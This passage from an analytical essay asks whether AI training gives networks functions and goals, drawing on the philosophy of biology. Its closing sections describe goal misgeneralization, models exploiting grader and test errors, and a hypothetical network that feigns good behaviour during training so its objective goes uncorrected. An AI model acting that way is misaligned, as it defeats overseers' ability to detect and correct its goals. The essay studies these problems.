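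This picture assumes that training can adjust each score separately. In a neural network, the same parameters help set every score in every situation, so making one action more likely also changes the probabilities of actions the agent never tried. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) adapts the rule to such networks by using the natural gradient for the step from scores to probabilities and the ordinary gradient for the step from parameters to scores. Most training uses the ordinary gradient throughout, so the replicator equation is only an approximation for most networks.

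### A contest among eight answers

Developers often train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a grader gives each one a reward. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) gives the standard formula for an answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

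Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. If seven answers were correct, each of them would have an advantage of only about +0.38. If all eight get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the group has no effect on the parameters.

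Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) write in *Rate or Fate?* that GRPO "is like a *natural selection*", and their experiments support the comparison. They trained a small language model to write Python code, using a deliberately corrupted grader. Their theory predicts that good answers spread if the grader passes them more often than bad ones, and that bad answers take over if the reverse is true. The model's accuracy rose and fell as predicted. So answers spread because the grader passes them, whether or not they are good.

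This comes close to Garson's requirement. The answers actually exist, since the model writes each one before the grader scores it. Answers of a given kind then become more common because of what earlier ones did. The kinds also compete, because their probabilities add up to 1 and one can gain only if others lose. An individual answer doesn't survive or have offspring, but Garson already accepts trial-and-error learning, in which the animal keeps a disposition to pull the lever rather than any particular pull.

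We shouldn't put much weight on the fact that GRPO compares each answer with its group. When an answer's reward depends on that answer alone, subtracting the group's mean reward reduces noise without changing the update's average direction. But developers sometimes reward an answer for being different from the rest of its group, so that the model doesn't keep writing the same thing. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO then trains each answer to beat the others in its group. They liken this to selection in small populations, where an individual can gain by harming its neighbours as well as by helping itself.

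In a group of two, both answers get the same bonus for being different, so it cancels out. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a model trained in pairs to match the spread of human answers to opinion surveys would give only the majority's answer. It did, and its error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected version of the method, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group, reduced the error to 0.08. Comparing training to a contest among rivals is more than a loose metaphor, since it led to a correct prediction about a trained model.

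Barzdukas and colleagues show that such selection can also change behaviour that the reward does not target. They first trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the question is labelled A and refuses when it is labelled B. "Bob" does the opposite. The model played each about half the time. They then used GRPO, with eight answers per question, to reward correct answers to questions labelled A. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the questions under the two labels were identical.

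Although nobody rewarded the refusals on B, they spread because they belonged to the same character as the correct answers on A, much as a neutral mutation can spread by being part of a useful gene. On the etiological account, answering A questions is therefore a function of Alice's way of responding, while refusing B questions is a side effect. Barzdukas and colleagues built this model to be a mixture of two characters, and ordinary models may not separate into characters so clearly. But they found the same pattern in a version without names, where the model reasoned in English in one character and in Chinese in the other. Rewarding correct answers to B questions raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A questions from 40% to 95%, though the reward did not depend on language.

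Selection of this kind requires variants to select from. Rad and colleagues point out that if the model never produces a correct answer to a question, there is nothing to reinforce. In their equations, a kind of answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Mutation supplies new variants in evolution, but here they come only from the randomness with which the model picks its words and from the side effects of changing parameters that many answers share.

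### Learning without trials

Supervised learning has no such contest. Suppose the same probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, belong to two possible next words in a passage, and the first word is the one that actually comes next. The gradient raises the first word's score at a rate of 0.9 and lowers the second's at the same rate, without the network having to produce the right word. If the right word had a probability of one in a thousand, a reinforcement learner would need about a thousand attempts, on average, to produce it and get a reward, while a supervised learner would be corrected immediately.

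The two words compete for probability, but the right word doesn't gain it because of any effect that word had. The derivative gives the effect of a small change without anyone making it, so nobody tries both words and compares the results. On Garson's theory, the right word becomes more likely by instruction, not selection.

Gradient descent does still resemble selection in some respects. Suppose a few units in an image classifier happen to respond weakly to dogs' ears, and this slightly improves its guesses. Gradient descent will tend to strengthen them because of that improvement. The strong ear detector in the finished network then exists partly because its weaker predecessor helped, which satisfies Wright's formula. The detector also meets the causal part of Garson's requirement, since its useful effect came first and led to its growth, and it falls short only because it didn't displace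 a rival.

Garson needs a rival to exclude hard rocks and self-strengthening connections. One might say instead that the ear detector, unlike the leaking hose, grew because it improved the performance of a larger system. That seems sensible, but it changes the theory by replacing competition with contribution to a larger system.

### A genome and a list of weights

Some writers on AI think the comparison with evolution misleads more than it helps. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasises that natural selection works on a genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network directly. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or roughly 750 megabytes, and much of that is repetitive. Selection can add only a handful of bits per generation, and those bits have to work by influencing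 how a brain grows. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for each of billions of parameters from every batch of text.

The supplement argues that this affects what each process produces. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, and the simplest way for a few genes to achieve this was to build people who really were good friends. The genome was too small to specify every situation in which lying would help. A network can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so it can learn to sound friendly without being friendly. But the supplement grants that selection can sometimes find deeper solutions, because it can change how an organism is built, while gradient descent only adjusts the weights within a fixed design.

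This is a good reason not to expect training to reproduce human motives, but a weaker reason to deny that training confers functions. No etiological theorist makes functions depend on how much information a process carries or how compactly it stores that information. The argument also fits next-word prediction better than reinforcement learning. If a grader marks eight answers as right or wrong, the marks carry at most eight bits, which is closer to the pace of natural selection. The update combines the two processes. Trials determine which answers to favour, and derivatives are then used to change billions of parameters so that similar answers become more likely. Evolution has no equivalent of that second step, since a successful animal passes on copies of the genes it already has.

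In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, a question on the forum LessWrong, CuriousApe11 (2023) objects that comparing gradient descent to evolution is a comparison at the wrong level. Evolution shaped the brain's architecture and the rules by which it learns. Engineers choose both for a network, and gradient descent is itself a learning rule, so its natural counterpart would be the learning that happens in a brain during one lifetime. One reply proposes a simpler counterpart, the running and tumbling of *E. coli*. If CuriousApe11 is right, gradient descent is not much like evolution, but it could still confer functions, because Garson allows some kinds of learning to do so.

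On this view, the closest parallel to evolution is developers trying out designs and keeping the ones that perform best. Elber-Dorozko's *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience* describes a case from 2014 in which researchers used gradient descent to train networks with a variety of architectures to recognise objects in images, then selected the architecture that performed best.

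Elber-Dorozko warns against treating a program's history of optimization as equivalent to a brain's history. People's ability to play chess is a side effect of other abilities, since brains did not evolve for chess, whereas a chess program was optimized for chess itself. By the standard of evolutionary history, then, playing chess can be a function of the program without being a function of the brain.

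Selection by developers satisfies Garson's requirement more clearly than anything inside a single training run. The candidates all exist, each one's chances depend on how the others perform, and the winner stays in use because of what it did on the tests. But this selection can explain only the differences between candidates. If all of them learned to detect edges, choosing the best one does not explain why it detects edges, and so gives its edge detectors no function. A feature that every candidate shares can have a history of selection only through an earlier round of choosing or the training itself.

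## When a training history gives a whole system a goal

Even if training gives functions to the parts of a network, the network as a whole may not have a goal, just as a heart has a function but no goal. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) tries to identify what else a training history must include for the whole system to have a goal, and argues that reinforcement learning provides it but supervised learning does not.

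### Learning to respond to the world

Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that only a system that learns can act. On Dretske's account, a piece of behaviour B is an action if it comes about in the following way:

1. The system has an internal state R that tends to occur when some feature E is present in the environment.
2. The system learns to do B when it is in state R.
3. It learns this partly because R goes with E.

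When red pellets are in view, a bird's visual system enters a certain state. The bird pecks at a few pellets, likes them, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. It would not have learned this if the state had occurred at random, so the link between the state and the pellets helps explain the pecking. Dretske concluded that the state now represents red pellets, and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

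The learning requirement excludes thermostats and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour in midsummer. Both have an internal state that tracks something outside them and triggers a response, but neither learned the response. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin accepts the learning requirement but objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet.

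AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, was trained by supervised learning to sort images into 1,000 categories. During training, a pattern of activity inside the network came to occur mainly when the image showed a panda. Because of that correlation, training preserved the weights that led from this pattern to the answer "panda". AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, so its answers are actions and it is an agent, even though it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

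### Learning what an action leads to

Butlin's diagnosis is that AlexNet's answers have no effect on what it meets next. The next training image is the same whatever label the network gives this one. A reinforcement learner's outputs help to determine its next input, so to do well it generally has to learn how to reach situations where reward is available. Butlin's "instrumental view" turns this into a requirement. An entity is an agent if and only if:

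1. Through a process that includes learning, it comes to respond to different inputs with different outputs.
2. This process uses information about how outputs change later inputs, and its function is to increase a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction with the environment.

An episode is one run at a task, such as one maze, and the feedback is usually reward.

A method called Q-learning shows how training can meet the second condition. The learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. (Here s is a situation, not the list of parameters.) After each action, it adjusts the estimate in proportion to the temporal-difference error:

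R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that situation. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive when things look better than the old estimate implied.

Suppose a mouse at a junction can turn right to a crumb worth 0.2, which ends the episode, or left into an empty corridor. If it walks on, it reaches cheese worth 1. All the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update adds half the error to the estimate. The mouse happens to turn left on its first three runs.

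| Run | Error for turning left | New estimate for turning left | Error for walking on | New estimate for walking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

On the first run, the estimate for turning left doesn't change, because the estimate for walking on down the corridor is still 0. Walking on then brings the cheese, which raises the estimate for turning left to 0.225 on the second run. That is already more than the crumb will ever be worth, although turning left has never directly brought a reward. After many runs the estimate approaches 0.9. If γ were 0, the middle term of the formula would be 0, the estimate for turning left would stay at 0, and the mouse would end up taking the crumb.

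Butlin accepts methods that use this information less directly. After an episode ends, Monte Carlo control averages the total reward that followed each action. It keeps no record of which situation an action led to, but an action that leads somewhere good still gets a higher average. The simplest policy update, which strengthens an action in proportion to the reward that followed, should qualify for the same reason. Other methods use the information more directly. R-Max, for example, builds tables of what each action leads to and looks several steps ahead before choosing. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems which search ahead with a model like this can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

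AlexNet's history explains the panda detector by what the detector did, whereas the mouse's history explains a left turn by what left turns contributed to reward over a whole run. The whole system goes through the run, so this kind of history gives the whole system a goal. This is a modest sense of "goal", and Butlin does not mean it to capture the psychologists' distinction between goal-directed action and habit. If someone took the cheese away, a mouse that relied on stored estimates would keep turning left for a while, like a rat that keeps going to where the water used to be, but it would still have a goal in Butlin's sense.

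### Cases that test the view

A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts has what computer scientists call a bandit problem. A program can learn quickly which machine pays best, but Butlin says such programs are not generally agents, because pulling a lever doesn't change the situation the program faces next. Dretske's bird is in a similar position, since its reward comes immediately from the pellet it has just pecked. It passes the test only because its learning process could also have taught it to walk somewhere to find pellets. So the test has to apply to the learning process, not to what that process taught on one occasion. A program that used Q-learning on slot machines might then pass too.

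A planner that never learned is a harder case for Butlin. Suppose a program is given a complete map of a maze and calculates the shortest route to the cheese. Its moves are instrumental, but it learned nothing, and Butlin denies that it is an agent because it has too little autonomy. This is the least convincing of the verdicts. If someone moves a wall and corrects the map, the planner finds the new route at once, while the mouse with stored estimates has to learn again by trial and error. *Understanding Artificial Agency*, by Dung, avoids the problem by giving agency several dimensions. Dung counts a chess engine as minimally goal-directed, whatever the engine's origin, because we can predict its moves better by attributing goals to it. But Dung agrees with Butlin that sensitivity to later consequences adds to a system's agency only if the system learned it.

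Developers often stop training an agent once it is good enough and fix its parameters. Butlin prefers to judge agency by how a system's outputs come about rather than by whether it can still learn. A mouse with frozen parameters still turns left because left turns used to lead to cheese, so by this standard it is still an agent. This fits the etiological account, on which a heart is still for pumping in someone who will have no more children. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, criticise their field for treating learning as a search for a solution, after which learning can stop, and recommend studying agents that keep adapting. Whether an agent is still learning matters for predicting what it will do. If the cheese moves for good, an agent that is still learning may eventually find it, but a frozen one can do so only if its fixed policy already covers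 the change.

Suppose, as a last case, that engineers record what the trained mouse does in every situation and use supervised learning to make a second network do the same. Butlin holds that this copy is not an agent, even if its behaviour matches the mouse's perfectly. Its training compared each output with the recorded one and took no account of what the output led to, so cheese explains the copy's left turns only because it explains the recorded ones.

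But DNA copying is just as insensitive to what hearts do, and on Millikan's theory a copy of a copy still has a function if it exists because its ancestors had the right effect. If the engineers copied the mouse because it was good at finding cheese, the copy's left turns meet that standard. Butlin could reply that copying passes on functions but not goals. But if the original's goal came from the reasons training kept its outputs, it is hard to see why an exact copy of all those outputs would have no goal. An etiological theorist therefore has more reason to grant the copy a goal than Butlin allows.

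### Same behaviour, different history

The philosopher Nicholas Shea, on whose work Butlin draws, explains why history might matter even when it makes no difference to behaviour. Imagine two monkeys that lightning has assembled by chance, like Swampman. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. At first, we have no basis for saying that the second monkey is making a mistake. After a while, reaching for grapes has fed the first monkey, and its brain has learned from that success. If this monkey then starts reaching too far to the right, it is making a mistake.

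Shea combines history with a requirement about present behaviour. An outcome is a "task function" of a system if it is robust and there is a suitable explanation of why the system produces it. It is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions that might have prevented it. The explanation can be natural selection, learning from feedback, the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival, or deliberate design. A ball that shakes itself to the bottom of a crater gets there from many starting points, but its movements do not depend on any input, so reaching the bottom is not its task function. A task function does not have to help the system survive. Shea's examples include a robot designed to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up.

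Task functions belong to whole systems, so they are closer to goals than the function of an ear detector. But they don't distinguish AlexNet from the mouse. AlexNet labels pandas correctly in many different photographs because it learned from feedback, so labelling pandas is one of its task functions. The planner has the task function of reaching the cheese because its programmers designed it to do that. The copied mouse may have the same task function, but this too would come from design, since its training rewarded it for matching the recordings, not for reaching the cheese.

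Some philosophers would rather leave history out. Rosa Cao, for example, proposes a notion of function on which the history of selection does not itself matter. For prediction, this must be right in principle, because two systems with exactly the same dispositions will do the same things, and anyone who knew all the dispositions could ignore the history.

In practice, nobody knows all the dispositions of a large network, and its training history is evidence of how it would behave in untested situations. If the engineers recorded only the mouse's successful runs, the copy had no training in recovering from wrong turns, whereas the original took thousands of them while learning. The two might behave the same way in every maze the engineers try but differently after an unusual mistake.

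### Selection while the system runs

The selection that gives something a purpose may not have to be in the past. González de Prado and Saborido (2023), in *Biological Purposes Beyond Natural Selection*, argue that biological regulation is a kind of selection. In *E. coli*, the proteins that control tumbling prolong some runs and cut others short because of where they lead, and this gives the bacterium's movements the purpose of reaching higher concentrations of food. The pancreas does something similar when it releases insulin, which makes muscle and fat take up more sugar.

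This drops Garson's requirement of a population whose members affect one another's chances. Different levels of blood sugar don't compete. González de Prado and Saborido compare the case to an exam for a prize with only one candidate. The exam still selects, because the candidate would not have won with worse answers. To exclude rocks and marbles, they require a dedicated subsystem that adjusts the behaviour of the rest of the organism and that the organism sustains.

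Purposes of this kind help predict behaviour because the regulator is acting on that behaviour now. Suppose a bacterium's receptors respond to a useless new chemical as if it were food. Evolution did not give the bacterium the purpose of reaching that chemical, but regulation does, so the bacterium will swim towards it.

Without the demand for rivals, gradient descent seems to select the ear detector, much as the exam selects its only candidate. But the training program is not a part of the network that the network sustains, so the proposal as it stands doesn't cover this case. It also doesn't cover any AI system that does not maintain itself as an organism does. This restriction rules out counterexamples, but it doesn't follow from the idea of selection. The exam and the hiring process that González de Prado and Saborido use as models of selection would not meet it.

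If we relax the restriction, choices that a system makes while running could confer purposes. Suppose a coding agent writes a change to a program, runs tests, and keeps the change only if the tests pass. The change is there because it passed. The case is less clear if the agent predicts which change would pass and writes only that one, because a forecast of the effect, rather than the effect itself, then explains the change. González de Prado and Saborido also admit that a regulator sets a standard for what it regulates but has no purpose of its own unless something else regulates it. So if the tests contain an error, a change that exploits the error succeeds by the only standard available.

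### Pretrained and reward-trained language models

In 2022 Butlin denied that language models trained only to predict the next word were agents. During this training, a model's guess has no effect on the text it receives next, because a person has already written that text. When people later use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so an ability to steer the text would be useful, but the model has had no chance to learn to steer. Learning to look ahead at possible continuations would not make the model an agent if it did this only to predict the next word better.

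Butlin did think such a model could predict how a user will reply, and that it could act instrumentally if it could also evaluate where the conversation might go and choose its words accordingly. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2026) studies a related weakness called the knowing-doing gap, in which a language model fails to act on knowledge it has. The paper proposes reinforcement learning on the model's own written reasoning as a remedy.

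The other accounts give more support for attributing a goal to the pretrained model. Predicting the next word meets Shea's conditions for a task function, and Dung thinks accurate text prediction is the goal we should attribute to such models. According to the argument from copying, a word like "please" may keep its function when a model reproduces it, because the model learned it from people who used it to get help. But the model copied its habits from millions of writers who wanted different things, so the network as a whole has no single aim to inherit.

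Reinforcement learning changes this, though how much depends on the kind. In the older kind, which Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast with the newer one, the model receives a prompt, writes one response and gets a score, and the episode ends. Training maximises the expected value of r(a), the score for response a. In the newer kind, the model acts repeatedly in an environment that changes, and training maximises the expected value of

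Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)

which adds up the discounted rewards from every step t. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text game in which the model writes "go south", learns that it is now in front of a garden, and has to choose its next command. *Agent-R1* (2025) likewise treats each round of interaction as a separate step, with its own observation, action and change in the environment.

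If a whole response counts as one action, the older kind of training is a bandit problem, and on Butlin's view it does not produce an agent. But *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) treats each token, or fragment of a word, as an action, so every action changes the next input and the final score evaluates the whole sequence. On this description, a model that learns to write out its reasoning before answering behaves instrumentally, since training favours an intermediate step because it makes the right answer more likely. The token-level description seems better, since the model does choose its tokens one at a time. However, the environment is very limited. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* points out that the next situation is entirely predictable when a model is only completing text, while users and software tools can respond in unexpected ways.

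Training over many rounds removes most of this doubt. Suppose a model has to answer questions by searching the web and is rewarded only for the final answer. GRPO gives every part of an attempt the same advantage, so a search query gets as much credit as the answer it led to. *MLExpert* (2026) describes an earlier system, AgentFlow, that also uses the outcome of a whole attempt to train the decisions along the way. A pointless query in a successful attempt gets credit too, and this averages out only over many attempts. This is the indirect sensitivity of Monte Carlo control, which Butlin accepts as sufficient.

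*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) tests whether such training does more than make the model do more often what it could already do by imitation. Models try each task K times, and a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 96% chance of at least one success in 64 independent attempts. If training only made existing successes more frequent, the untrained model should catch up as K grows, but the trained models stayed ahead, both with GRPO and with two methods that give more detailed credit to individual steps. Most of the models named were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and no finite number of attempts can prove that the untrained model would never succeed. Still, the result suggests that the history of reward, and not imitation alone, explains some of what these models can do.

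So a language model meets Butlin's conditions if it has learned through many rounds of action and reward, but not if it has only learned to predict text. Many current models have a more complicated history. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using GRPO to train separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, and then training a single model to match the experts. This is close to Butlin's case of the copied agent, except that the single model learns from text it writes itself, so its outputs affect its later inputs. The training target at that stage is still agreement with the experts, not success at the task.

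*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the developers of K2-Horizon's largest model also trained separate experts by reinforcement learning, then combined the experts' weights and refined the merged model with supervised learning. This model inherited parameters that reward had shaped directly, whereas DeepSeek-V4's final model learned to reproduce the behaviour of models that reward had shaped. On Butlin's view, there is therefore a stronger case that K2-Horizon's model has a goal, even if the two models behave alike. If a model can acquire a goal by copying another model's behaviour, both have one. A model may even start copying before it receives any reward, since K2-Horizon's developers added records of agents at work to the training data before post-training.

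## Which goal training assigns and which goal the network pursues

If learning from reward gives an agent a goal, as Butlin argues, we still have to work out which goal. The coin in CoinRun always lay at the end of the level during training, so an agent would have behaved the same way whether its goal was to get the coin, reach the end or earn the reward. Philosophers of biology have debated the same problem in the case of a frog since 1990.

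### What the frog is aiming at

Frogs snap at anything small, dark and moving. In 1990 the philosopher Jerry Fodor used this behaviour to argue against theories that explain what a brain state represents by its history of selection. Suppose that where frogs evolved, the flies and the small, dark, moving things were always the same things. Snapping at one was then as useful as snapping at the other, so the history of selection doesn't show which of the two the brain state represents. The difference matters because a frog that snaps at a speck of dirt has made a mistake if it is after flies, but not if it is after small, dark, moving things. Fodor asked what the frog's brain state represents, but the same question arises about the goal of the snap.

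Most replies start from a distinction that the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated with a toy. *From Toys to Games* describes it as a stack of platforms, with holes that get smaller towards the bottom, and balls of different sizes and colours. Suppose the smallest balls all happen to be green. After shaking, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. There was selection *of* green balls, but selection *for* smallness. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, Sober (2008) defines selection of a trait as occurring when individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. Selection for a trait occurs only when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

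Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini later argued that when two traits always occur together, there can't be selection for one and not the other, because selection has no mind to tell them apart and no laws do so instead. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that this is the ordinary difference between a cause and a correlate. A heart's pumping, not its thumping, helped animals survive, whether or not anyone tests this. Biologists could test it by muffling some hearts and stopping others from pumping while keeping the noise.

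This separates the heart's pumping from its thumping, but it doesn't settle the case of the frog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that the frog got fed by responding to small dark moving things, so both the response and the food helped to cause the selection. Neither is a side effect, as the thumping is. Similarly, if a gene altered antelopes' haemoglobin so that they took up more oxygen, could move to higher ground and found richer pasture there, there would be selection for every step in that chain.

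Millikan argues that the frog's brain state represents food. On her view, it represents what had to be true for snapping to help ancestral frogs, which is that there was food where they snapped. Critics object that other things had to be true as well. For example, the insect had to be free of disease and there had to be no crow standing nearby, but nobody thinks the frog represents the absence of crows.

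Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, prefers to describe the frog's target as "flying insect" rather than stomach filler, nutrients or even reproduction. Catching an insect does a frog no good unless the insect reaches its stomach and is digested, but Papineau argues that each part of an animal has its own job. If the frog catches an insect but can't digest it, the fault lies with the stomach and not with the prey-catching system, whose job was only to catch the insect. In 2003 Papineau had thought there was no fact of the matter about which description was right.

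Karen Neander argued that the frog's visual state represents "small, dark, moving thing", because selection can't favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had, and the frog's visual system has never responded to nutritional value. On this view, a healthy frog that snaps at dirt makes no mistake, but a brain-damaged frog that tries to catch an experimenter's hand does. Papineau thinks this view rests on the false assumption that a trait in a healthy animal cannot malfunction merely because its surroundings are unhelpful.

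*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls indeterminacy one of the most important objections still without a satisfactory answer after three decades of proposals. Bergman suggests accepting that some representations really are indeterminate, much as some words are vague.

Neander's answer is more useful for predicting behaviour. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. Saying that a bacterium seeks oxygen-free water explains why the magnets evolved, but saying that it follows the magnetic field predicts what it will do near the bar magnet.

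Papineau also discusses an imaginary animal, the kimu, that approaches anything red. This habit spread only because it leads kimu up hills at sunrise, away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. If the visual state that triggers the habit never does anything else, Papineau sees nothing wrong with saying that it represents safety rather than red. But if the same visual system also helped kimu to find apples and avoid blood, only "red" would explain its success in all these tasks. So an agent that uses one internal signal for many tasks gives us more evidence of what that signal represents than an agent with a single task does.

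### Running past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test whether agents could cope with levels they had never seen. The character starts at the far left, touching an obstacle kills it, and only the coin brings a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. Agents that ran past it still dodged the obstacles. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to use them for the wrong goal.

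In training, the coin lay next to a wall at the end of the level, so the agents might have learned to go to the wall. To test this, the experimenters made the wall permeable. The agents that reached it kept going right and passed through it every time, in 114 trials. "Move right" therefore describes the behaviour better than "go to the wall" or "get the coin".

Later work by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) confirmed the main result. They trained an agent on 100,000 *CoinRun* levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that chose at random between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably ran into most of its coins by chance. In one level, the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

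Whether running past the coin was a mistake on the etiological account depends on whose reasoning we extend to the agent. Millikan's implies that it was, because the agent's behaviour earned a reward only when it led to the coin. Papineau's leads to the same conclusion and also covers the steps after the coin. When the agent touches the coin, the program records a reward, which changes the parameters and makes similar behaviour more likely. But the policy has fulfilled its function once the agent reaches the coin, so if the program then fails to record the reward, the failure is not the policy's. Neander's reasoning suggests that running past the coin was not a mistake. If the network never became sensitive to the coin, training cannot have favoured such a sensitivity, and the agent was doing what it had learned to do.

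Sober's distinction doesn't settle which of these answers is right. The reward depended on the coin, and if someone had moved the coin during training, running to the end would no longer have been rewarded. But running right was also how the agent reached the coin, so it helped cause the reward and didn't merely accompany it. In this respect it was like the frog's response to small dark moving things.

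Unlike frogs' ancestors, developers can change the training so that the two properties no longer always occur together. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents were much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins elsewhere too.

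A few exceptions are not always enough, however. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves a simple result that explains why. Suppose 1% of training mazes have the cheese outside its usual corner, and an agent can earn at most 1 in any maze. A policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best possible score can end with this policy. In experiments, ordinary training produced agents that pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals in two of the games, and about 1% in a third.

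The remedy is to pick training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. A policy that ignores the cheese has high regret in mazes where the cheese has moved, so the method picks those mazes more often. When such mazes made up 1% of the total, agents trained by regret went to the cheese, while agents trained the ordinary way still failed to. But the method requires an estimate of the best possible score, and in a more complicated game with keys and chests, a poor estimate made one version do worse than ordinary training.

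### Reward as a cause and as a target

"Move right" fits what the agents did, but that doesn't show that they had the goal of reaching the end. They might have been pursuing the reward itself, which they could no longer find, or they might have had no single goal.

Reward is the obvious candidate for the goal that training assigns on some etiological views, since Butlin defines an agent partly by a learning process whose function is to increase reward. For language models, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) similarly suggests that the function of a set of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued against expecting trained agents to pursue reward in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. Reward only sets how much the parameters change, so training doesn't require the network to represent reward or to act because it expects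 reward. Turner compares reward to a chisel, which shapes an object but isn't the object's purpose. An agent that has never tampered with its own reward counter has never been rewarded for doing so, so training hasn't taught it to try.

An etiological theorist can accept all this. Frogs' ancestors passed on their genes because they caught insects, but a frog can snap at an insect without any idea of reproduction. Similarly, a policy's training history can give it the function of getting reward while the policy pursues something else.

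A better objection to Turner is that reward and the intended outcome often differ during training. If a grader sometimes passes bad answers, a model that aims at whatever the grader passes will get more reward than one that aims at good answers. Like moving the coin, such errors separate the two goals, but here training favours the pursuit of reward. A model that can work out more about its grader can gain more from these errors. The objection seems right, though such training could also produce something narrower than a desire for reward, such as a habit of making tests pass.

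Another objection is that some agents contain a part that estimates reward. The CoinRun agents had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. If any part had learned what the reward depended on, it should have been the critic. But Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images and found that they were much higher near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. This supports Turner, since even a part trained to predict reward had learned to value the wall, which merely coincided with reward.

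The evidence also makes it doubtful that the network has a single goal. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through. In the game with keys and chests, agents trained in levels where keys were scarce and earned rewards only for opening chests. When keys were plentiful, they collected them all before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. Sometimes they got stuck trying to reach the pictures of keys they already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. We could call this a goal of collecting keys, but no part of the training singled out that goal.

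### Objectives inside the network

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues look for the goal inside the network. Training searches for parameters that score well, and it might find a network that runs its own search, comparing possible plans by a standard it represents internally. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its standard the mesa-objective, to distinguish it from the base objective used in training. They compare this to evolution, which favoured genes that spread and produced people who make plans to get food, status and love.

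The mesa-objective may differ from the base objective because, as with the frog and CoinRun, several standards would have led to good results in training. Hubinger and colleagues add a possibility with no parallel in the frog's case. A network that understood it was in training might behave well to keep training from changing its objective, and its good behaviour would then be no evidence about that objective.

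This account locates the goal in an inner state that represents an endpoint and helps to cause the behaviour, which is roughly where Okasha would look for it. On this view, a network can have a goal whatever its history, and having been rewarded in training doesn't guarantee that it has one.

Langosco and colleagues reply that their results do not depend on any of this. An agent can competently pursue the wrong goal without an internal search, and they don't claim that theirs had one. A CoinRun agent might need only a tendency to press right and some reflexes for avoiding monsters. Conversely, a network could search for ways to achieve what its designers wanted and still cause harm through the means it chose. So evidence of goal misgeneralization is not evidence of a learned objective in Hubinger's sense. To find one, researchers would need to identify the standard inside the network and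 show that changing it changes the network's plans.

### How rewarded shortcuts spread

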